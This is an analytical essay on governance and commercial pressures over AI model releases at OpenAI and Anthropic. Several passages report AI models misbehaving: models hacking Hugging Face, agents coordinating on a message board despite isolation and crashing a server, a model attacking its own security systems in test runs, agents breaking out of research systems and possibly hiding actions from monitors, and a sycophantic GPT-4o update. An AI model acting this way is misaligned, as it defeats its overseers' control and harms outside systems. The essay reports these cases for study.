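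India and Bing Chat are better evidence about ordinary releases than the fight over Altman. In both cases Microsoft had access to the model and went ahead with a product it wanted to offer, without needing to replace a director or win over OpenAI's employees. The directors couldn't have intervened before the India trial began, because nobody had told them about it.

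## Who can halt a release at OpenAI today?

OpenAI's directors learned of Microsoft's GPT-4 trial in India by chance. OpenAI's board now has a committee with written authority to stop a release, and OpenAI has confirmed that authority in commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Microsoft gave up several of its special rights in agreements of October 2025 and April 2026. But it kept a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, and neither company has explained what the licence lets Microsoft do with a model that OpenAI holds back.

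### The foundation and the corporation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, got a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion.

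The foundation owns slightly less of the corporation than Microsoft does but has far more power over it, because it also holds special Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors. The memorandum also gives the foundation "the power" to remove directors, but not the sole power, so other shareholders may be able to remove them too. Even then, only the foundation could choose the replacements, so Microsoft would struggle to get a board more willing to release a model by forcing out directors who had delayed it.

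OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan after pressure from both attorneys general, who supervise charities, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for a list of commitments.

Under one commitment, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the rule for an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors may accept a costly delay but may also weigh its cost to shareholders. The commitment would be hard to enforce, because a director who wants the revenue can argue, perhaps sincerely, that the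 mission suffers if a less careful competitor gets ahead.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a launch. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. The corporation also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee's remit covers developing models as well as deploying them, so it should be able to intervene in training too.

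Zico Kolter chairs the committee. He sits on the foundation's board but not the corporation's. He may attend the corporation's board meetings as an observer, and he must receive whatever its directors receive. The two states' documents don't name the committee's other members. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September, when Kolter was the only foundation director without a seat on the corporation's board. This implies that the other committee members all sit on both boards.

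The attorneys general required a second foundation-only director by late October 2026. OpenAI had not named one at the time of the review. It had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The committee's members all work part-time, and the review found no public evidence that they had their own staff to help check what the company told them.

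OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or said what counts as "safety and security". A model that helps people build weapons would clearly count, but the GPT-4o update that flattered its users in April 2025 is less clear, since OpenAI could have treated it as a matter of product quality and left the committee out. The foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto.

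There is now some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the business. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. When the restructuring went through, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever done so.

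Kolter's sworn testimony is encouraging, but he didn't say which models the committee had delayed or for how long. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it had asked only for short delays on models that weren't ready anyway. Kolter described no case in which managers wanted to launch and had to give way, which would be the clearest evidence of the committee's power.

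Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the same court that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe the committee's role, but his description is still odd because the nonprofit has the power to stop a launch.

### Microsoft's revised terms

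Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft had no rights to what came afterwards. According to Fortune (2025), people saw this as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The October agreement required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. It also extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, so OpenAI lost most of the benefit of declaring it.

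The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) summarised the new agreement in a short statement. The table compares the two announcements. Neither company has published the full contracts.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | To 2032; exclusive until AGI | To 2032; no longer exclusive |
| Models built after AGI | Included, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Not mentioned |
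| Confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Sales through other clouds | Mostly barred for OpenAI's API | Allowed, but products "ship first" on Microsoft's cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, up to a total cap |

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in exchange it no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue when it resells them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

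The cap on its revenue share may weaken Microsoft's interest in quick launches. Without the cap, a delay that costs OpenAI $500 million in sales would cost Microsoft $100 million. But if OpenAI is going to reach the cap before 2030 anyway, Microsoft gets the same total a little later. The companies haven't disclosed the cap, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters. Microsoft also owns more than a quarter of OpenAI, so it would still want the company's value to rise.

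OpenAI's promise to ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, resembles the parity clause that American competition officials found in an earlier partnership. The promise governs the order of launches and doesn't oblige OpenAI to launch anything. OpenAI can launch elsewhere first if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. Read literally, both conditions have to hold, so OpenAI might have to wait if Microsoft were merely slow. The quoted wording comes from the announcement, and the contract's wording may well be more sensible.

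Microsoft's power to forbid a release has shrunk further, but some of it may remain. The October agreement let OpenAI publish open-weight models only if they "meet requisite capability criteria". The companies did not publish the criteria, and the April statement does not mention them.

### Could Microsoft use a model that OpenAI withholds?

OpenAI might finish a model, judge it too dangerous to sell and keep it in-house. The published terms do not settle whether Microsoft may then have a copy, or what it could do with one.

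Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's "models and products" and does not explicitly limit them to those OpenAI has released. Under the terms announced in October, Microsoft also had rights for several more years to "research IP", which included models "intended for internal deployment or research only". Its rights therefore extended, in some form, to models that OpenAI did not intend to release.

OpenAI could reply that a right to use its technology doesn't entitle Microsoft to receive a model on a particular day, much less to sell it. The announcement defines research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models. Microsoft might be free to study those methods for its own work but have no right to put OpenAI's unreleased model into Bing. Neither announcement gives a date for handing models over or requires Microsoft to wait until OpenAI has launched.

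GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI built to sell but shelved in September 2026, is hard to classify. It could still count as an ordinary model, which Microsoft can use until 2032, or it could have become an internal one, to which Microsoft's rights end sooner and may always have been narrower. There is no public sign that Microsoft offered the model to customers, but that could be because it had no right to, never received the model or didn't want a product that OpenAI had rejected.

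The phrase "appropriate safety guardrails" might protect OpenAI, but it applies only to models built after AGI, and the companies haven't said who decides what is appropriate. If OpenAI decides, it has something close to a veto over Microsoft's use of its most powerful future models, but if Microsoft decides, the phrase gives OpenAI little protection.

The Safety and Security Committee might be able to stop OpenAI from sending Microsoft the weights, since handing over a dangerous model is surely an action relating to safety. Withholding them might put OpenAI in breach of the licence. The committee would have no direct power over a copy Microsoft already held, because it oversees only OpenAI and the companies OpenAI controls. The joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to cover this gap, but neither announcement mentions the board.

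The same gap could affect a restricted release. OpenAI limits dangerous uses of a model partly by training it to refuse them, and partly by running separate software to detect misuse and checking suspicious accounts. The refusals come with the weights, but the other protections work only if whoever runs the model also runs them, and the announcements don't specify whether Microsoft must do so.

Publicity may protect OpenAI better than the contract does. In 2023, OpenAI privately warned Microsoft about Bing Chat, and the public learned of the warnings months later. If OpenAI announced today that a model was unsafe and Microsoft released it a week later, Microsoft would take nearly all the blame for whatever went wrong. This deterrent is weaker if OpenAI delays a model without explaining why.

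### The August pauses and the limits on Astra

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face. It reported that it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a further pause for internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules. The company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out that Astra had a Critical level of skill at cyberattacks.

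The two-week pause in reinforcement learning became public on 18 August. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack. OpenAI never named the model, so outsiders can't judge how much the company gave up by deactivating it.

In its posts, OpenAI attributes all these decisions to "we". Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, briefed reporters on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but that doesn't mean he made the decisions. The Safety and Security Committee was to oversee the investigation into the attack, but it is unknown whether it ordered the pauses, approved them or was only told about them. No partner objected in public.

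On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said it would release the model anyway, with limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and worked out how to exploit them. At first, only a small group of testers would get Astra's help with advanced cybersecurity work, a restriction also reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). More people defending computer systems would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI did not name the testers in its post, so it isn't clear whether Microsoft was among them.

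OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor. It set up a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests written to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections would still have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

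OpenAI had said it would update its safety framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version set no safeguards for such a model. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not done so when it designated Astra as Critical. The company therefore wrote the standard for a Critical model and judged Astra against it in the same few weeks, while preparing to sell the model. The committee could have refused the release, but there is no public record of whether it reviewed it.

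### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's second pause, from about 20 September to 1 October, covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its most advanced models, according to The Tribune. After a research model reached the internet, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found several ways to do it. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before resuming training.

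Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, said they had themselves found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not checked the fixes.

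OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same weeks. This is the only one of these decisions in which the company is known to have abandoned a model it had planned to sell. Nobody has reported who made the decision. It can't be one of the two delays Kolter described, since he testified four months earlier. No partner objected publicly, and as far as outsiders know, none gained access to the model.

OpenAI sold a smaller related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which was a partial substitute for customers who wanted something newer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut its prices for input and output by 20%. Customers got a better and cheaper model in November, which probably limited the commercial damage.

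The replacement is also more dangerous in at least one respect. OpenAI rated it Critical for cyberattacks, like its predecessor, and High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. No earlier public OpenAI model had been rated High for self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). In response, OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters, and made the model available to paying subscribers and through its API.

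### Why did OpenAI stop in August and not in June?

OpenAI's reliance on larger companies didn't prevent the pauses, but the pauses were less disruptive than they look. OpenAI halted work on future models while it went on selling its existing ones, so customers never lost a product. The pauses did delay research and upgrades.

OpenAI's conduct in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack looks worse. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's technical report and other published accounts. OpenAI's agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. On 27 June, incident response staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, days before the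 attack.

OpenAI had the same shareholders and suppliers in June as in August, and no outside company needed to approve a halt to an internal test. Its staff kept the test going because they underestimated the danger. Nothing in the record suggests that Microsoft or anyone else pressed them to continue, so ownership doesn't explain the mistake, except perhaps by adding to a general sense of hurry. By August, though, the attack had happened, Hugging Face had reported it to the police and the whole industry was watching. Two state attorneys general also held written promises from OpenAI about exactly this kind of decision.

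The power to halt work has since moved further down the company. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. These employees may matter more for halting training and testing than the Safety and Security Committee, whose part-time members would be unlikely to convene that quickly. But they can act only on what the monitors detect. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone had told the committee about the trouble in May and June.

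The September pause suggests that the new caution was more than a reaction to bad publicity. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days over an incident that it says it contained, and that did much less harm than the July attack. OpenAI was under close scrutiny by then, and another public failure would have been very expensive, so its motives may have been partly commercial.

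## Do Amazon and Google have a say in Anthropic's releases?

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares carry almost no votes. Control belongs mainly to Anthropic's seven founders and a small independent trust. Anthropic had to describe its ownership in a prospectus before it went public on 19 November 2026. This makes Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic somewhat easier to study than Microsoft's remaining hold on OpenAI's releases, which depends on a licence that neither company has published.

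### Stakes without votes

Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares, which Anthropic issues mainly to business partners. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the final prospectus puts Amazon at 14.6% of the company and Google at 13.4%, down from 14.7% and 13.7% in an earlier version.

Google's figure includes about $10 billion of shares it bought in a private sale alongside the listing. Nvidia spent the same amount, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought the rest of the $26 billion on offer. All the shares in the private sale were Class N. Most of the seven buyers also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity.

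Amazon did not take part in that sale. Its stake comes from earlier investments, including convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. That price was about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), while investors in the public offering paid $83.

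Anthropic's final prospectus puts Amazon's stake at 14.6%, but NDTV Profit reports that the company's filing caps it at 12%. The cap limits how many notes Amazon can convert, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*, which cites Bloomberg, and this resolves most of the apparent contradiction. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own 23.8%. Asianet Newsable quotes the filing as saying that Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap, so Amazon apparently could have taken more shares and chose not to.

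It is still unclear what the 12% is a percentage of. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares would be exactly 12% of 16 billion. Anthropic had roughly 13 billion shares after the offering, and would have about 18 billion if every option and note became a share, judging by the valuation that Clubic gives. A count that included some of those potential shares would produce the 12%. Alternatively, the cap may ignore the preferred stock that Nolan (2026) says Amazon also held before the listing. Either way, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's existing shares.

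The size of Amazon's stake makes no difference to its power over releases, since Class N shares would carry no general vote even at 23.8%. Google has a similar limit of 14.99%, which it hasn't reached.

Class N holders can vote where Delaware law requires it, mainly on changes to the company's charter that would harm their class of shares. Amazon holds 33.9% of the class and Google 31.6%, so together they could block such a change. This protects their investment but gives them no say over model releases. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become ordinary voting shares, and the buyer gets voting rights that the seller didn't have.

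NDTV Profit reports that Amazon also has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board. In 2024, the British competition authority described Amazon's right to advise Anthropic's managers, but it isn't clear whether Amazon still has that right.

### The founders' share and the trust's share

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate votes from money in an unusual way.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
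|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Amazon, Google, other partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Only where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

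The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose those three by themselves. According to Financial Express, the founders vote among themselves on how to use their single Class F share, with one vote each. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Lichtenberg (2026) describes those rules in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* and notes that founders could give away 98% of their own shares and keep their say over the controlling vote.

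A serious disagreement among the founders would therefore give more power to public shareholders, who may be less patient about a delayed model, but Amazon and Google would still have no say.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic set it up in 2023 with the power to elect a gradually increasing number of them, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, a majority. But one of those four seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner, so the trust can choose only three directors entirely on its own.

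The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, but must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee to consist of independent directors, but it exempts companies that another party controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

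### What it would take to stop a launch

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to launch a model that the trustees considered too dangerous. The trust could not forbid the launch or, as NDTV Profit points out, dismiss him. It could only replace the directors it elects. With four new directors in place, the board could order a delay and, if Amodei refused, replace him.

The trustees have real power to replace directors, but using it would take time. They would first have to learn about the danger, then agree that it justified dismissing directors, and then find four people willing to join the board during the dispute. The launch might happen before they finished. OpenAI's board needed none of those steps to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and it still had to take him back.

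The existing directors could act much faster, and the four whom the trust elects could outvote the founders' three. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it warns investors in its prospectus that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, lowering its share price. Directors who voted for a delay would therefore be doing what shareholders had been told to expect.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, according to a Reuters article on KSL. The article doesn't describe the committee's powers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a written right to halt a release. A similar right would give Anthropic's committee far more control over releases than a purely advisory role would.

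Amazon and Google have no part in this process. They could argue with Dario Amodei about a release, as any large customer could. They also could not easily buy control of Anthropic the way Google bought control of DeepMind. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that, according to the prospectus, the founders' votes could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult.

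The same chain of authority applies if somebody wants to force a release. The trust could in principle appoint directors who favoured a quicker launch, and the founders could elect three such directors. A partner could only try to persuade one of them, or write a delivery date into a commercial contract.

### Can the founders overrule the trust?

The blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' power comes from Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Class E expires when the founders' share does, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

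This limit matters most in the kind of dispute the trust is supposed to settle, such as when the trustees replace the board to stop a launch that the founders and most of the staff want. The founders and staff might be able to reverse that decision. If so, the trust could restrain the founders only while the staff were divided or on the trust's side.

One reason to want an override is that trustees choose their own successors and answer to nobody else. Without one, a trust that went badly wrong would be very hard to correct. The filing says that Anthropic wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and according to KSL, Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't support its mission gets the trust's share. Even then, directors would have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public purpose.

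The choice of who can overrule the trust also helps a little. Employees who have pledged the most to charity have the most Class E votes and the least to gain personally from a higher share price. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. But a rising price still means more money for the charities they care about, and people who built a model tend to want others to use it.

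The override gives nothing to Amazon or Google. Wherever the trust is weak, the power goes to people inside Anthropic.

thezvi also criticises the trust itself, saying that it looks like a good-governance body and not an AI safety body. The current trustees' careers support this. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. They are accomplished people who could probably spot a dishonest chief executive or a reckless budget. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, and the fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

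Anthropic has described the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance in October 2026, so its 2023 explanation is the closest thing to a reply. It said then that the trust was meant to make directors balance shareholders' interests against the public's "at key junctures" when Anthropic's decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. The trustees don't need to assess a model themselves if they choose directors who will take the assessment seriously.

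That answer is fair for most years, but less convincing when managers say a model is safe, some of their researchers disagree, and the directors side with the managers. The trustees would then have to decide whether the directors had been careless or merely disagreed with the researchers, which they could hardly do without some understanding of the technical dispute. They could hire advisers, but the advisers would need access to the model and test results, which Anthropic's managers control.

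Competition may influence release dates more than either the trust or the partners do. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as telling investors that the company won't slow down alone. Anthropic will admit outside evaluators, as Dario Amodei promised in September, but the rest of his proposal for slower development depends on other companies agreeing. thezvi also thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so it may make the company sound more commercial than it is. Even so, this one suggests that Anthropic's managers worry more about losing to OpenAI than about displeasing Amazon.

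### Mythos Preview and the summer pauses

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), the company gave the model to about 50 partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic said it limited access because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model broadly.

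A cloud company would have had reasons to like and to dislike this decision. It earns a commission when its customers use Claude, so it earns nothing from a model it can't offer them. But its own systems are an obvious target for attackers, and a restricted release gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before others can use the same model to exploit them. For a company as large as Amazon or Google, a couple of months of commission on one model is small compared with the cost of a serious breach.

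The restriction was also fairly short. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June, about two months after saying that nobody could safely release a model of its class. Better safeguards may explain the change. eido-askayo reports that people had spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat one of Anthropic's newer protection systems without finding a universal way around it.

A few days after that launch, Fable 5 was taken off the market, partly because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. This is Amazon's clearest known effect on an Anthropic release. A less scrupulous partner that sold a competing model could use a similar finding to delay a launch on purpose.

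Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. By then, its models had hacked into other organisations' systems, as OpenAI's had. Like OpenAI's pauses, these steps affected future models and tests but did not stop sales of Claude.

Amazon and Google had little to lose from such a pause, because they still earned commissions on Claude and Anthropic still owed them its minimum payments for computing power. They may even have welcomed it. Amazon has built a data-centre campus, Rainier, to train and run Anthropic's models, so a model that escaped during training could attack somebody while running on Amazon's machines.

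These incentives are only indirect evidence of what the partners did. Neither eido-askayo's account of the Mythos restriction nor Zinner's of the prospectus describes Amazon or Google pressing Anthropic to release, restrict or pause anything, though private conversations about a launch would be unlikely to appear in either. Zinner also notes that the suppliers' contracts contain rights over financing, deliveries and unpaid rent, but that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

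Anthropic was at least in a strong financial position to refuse. Its filing, as quoted by thezvi, shows it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion. It could have gone many months without a new model before it needed anyone's help, although Amazon and Google had supplied part of the money.

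### Selling Claude through competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude on their clouds and also develop their own models. According to Clubic, a business that uses Claude through its cloud account pays the cloud company, which keeps a commission and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit, and about 44% over the first nine months, according to Clubic.

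If both figures count the same sales, the clouds' share of Anthropic's revenue fell to about 40% in the third quarter, or about $6.7 billion of $16.8 billion. The drop suggests that sales through Anthropic's own channels were growing faster than sales through the clouds.

A cloud company could use this position to influence a release. It could decline to offer a model, which would block the release for customers who buy only through that cloud. It could also favour its own models, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus. Losing a tenth of its sales through the clouds in this way would cost Anthropic about $670 million a quarter. An Anthropic executive who wanted to stay on good terms with a cloud company might avoid delaying a model that the cloud company had already promised to its customers.

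The right to sell a model on commission is narrower than Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products. A reseller has no obvious claim to a model that Anthropic has decided not to sell, unless its partnership contract gives it access to the underlying technology.

Harming Anthropic would also reduce the value of Amazon's investment. By early December 2026, Amazon's Anthropic shares and unconverted notes were worth $386 billion, or 13.6% of Amazon's market value, according to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* (2026). A 2% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon $7.7 billion on paper, more than Anthropic earned through all three clouds in the third quarter. Amazon can't avoid this risk by selling first, because its agreements with the banks that ran the offering restrict sales for up to a year.

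The same stake gives Amazon a reason to dislike delays, since investors might respond to a delay by driving down Anthropic's share price. Amazon would usually do best to argue privately for an early launch and support Anthropic publicly whatever it decides. Microsoft has much less money in Anthropic, so it would lose less by favouring a competing model.

Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department strained the relationship in a different way. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, sanctioned Anthropic under two laws on government supply chains, according to Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk.

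The three cloud companies also sell to the government, so they had a reason to distance themselves from Anthropic. If they had all stopped selling Claude, Anthropic would have lost close to half its revenue and might have had to change the terms on which it offered its models. The clouds still brought in billions of dollars for Anthropic in the third quarter, so they hadn't all stopped. But those figures cover all customers, and a cloud company could have dropped Claude from its Defense Department services without changing them much.

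## Do compute contracts make it harder to pause?

Compute contracts mainly affect the last of the four questions about an outside company's power, whether that company can make waiting costly. Amazon and Google can't vote on Anthropic's releases, but they can bill Anthropic even in a month when it launches nothing. Anthropic had to disclose many of its contract terms before it went public, so outsiders can estimate how much a delay would cost it.

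### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic has minimum-spend contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so it must pay each of them a set amount over several years even if it uses less computing power. The figures below come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and reflect the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026. Google's minimum had been about $114.5 billion in the version filed a week earlier. The SpaceX contract works differently, and its terms come from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

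| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above, and it can drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
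| SpaceX | At most $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The Google and Amazon contracts each have a "true-up" clause, which makes Anthropic pay the difference if it spends less than it committed to. If Anthropic had bought only $100 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $10 billion and get nothing for it.

A short pause might not trigger that clause. Amazon's minimum averages $11 billion a year, so three months at that rate account for about $2.75 billion. Anthropic would have years to make up a shortfall if Amazon checks only the total at the end, but would owe the money much sooner if Amazon also checks every year.

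Anthropic accepts these terms partly because flexible capacity is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones. That was a main cause of its $567 million operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

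Anthropic's customers have made far weaker commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, which would cover less than two months of computing bills at the following year's average rate.

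### Renting from a competitor

SpaceX owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude, and also rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic. The rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The chips are rented under separate agreements, whose initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

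This makes the SpaceX capacity much easier to give up than Amazon's or Google's, but the notice period removes the benefit in a short pause. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a three-month pause, it would still pay about $9.3 billion, and it would lose the machines just as it needed them again. In a twelve-month pause, it would save nine months' rent, or about $28 billion. According to Financial Express, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it competes for computing power with some of the world's richest technology companies, so it might then have trouble replacing the machines.

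SpaceX can also cancel the contract by giving notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, could threaten to cut off Anthropic's access to the machines unless it changed its plans for a model. As a competitor, he would gain more from a delayed Claude release than from an early one, so he would have little reason to press for a launch. Cancelling would also cost SpaceX up to $37 billion a year in rent until it found another tenant. Zinner describes the right to cancel but no case of SpaceX using it or threatening to.

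The stricter contracts give Anthropic some protection from threats like this. If Amazon can't cancel, it can't respond to a decision it dislikes about a model by withdrawing its machines. Contracts that are easier to leave may therefore make a long pause less expensive than stricter ones do, but give the supplier more influence over it.

Anthropic is trying to rent less from its competitors. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, it leases computing equipment itself and has other companies provide the buildings and electricity. Payments under one five-year lease total $125.2 billion before interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). This strategy would give Google and Amazon less power over Anthropic, but Anthropic would still owe fixed lease payments during a pause.

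### Why the published totals differ

Reported totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. The lowest figure is from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. In that draft, Microsoft's minimum was only $31.4 billion and the SpaceX agreements came to at most $84.5 billion.

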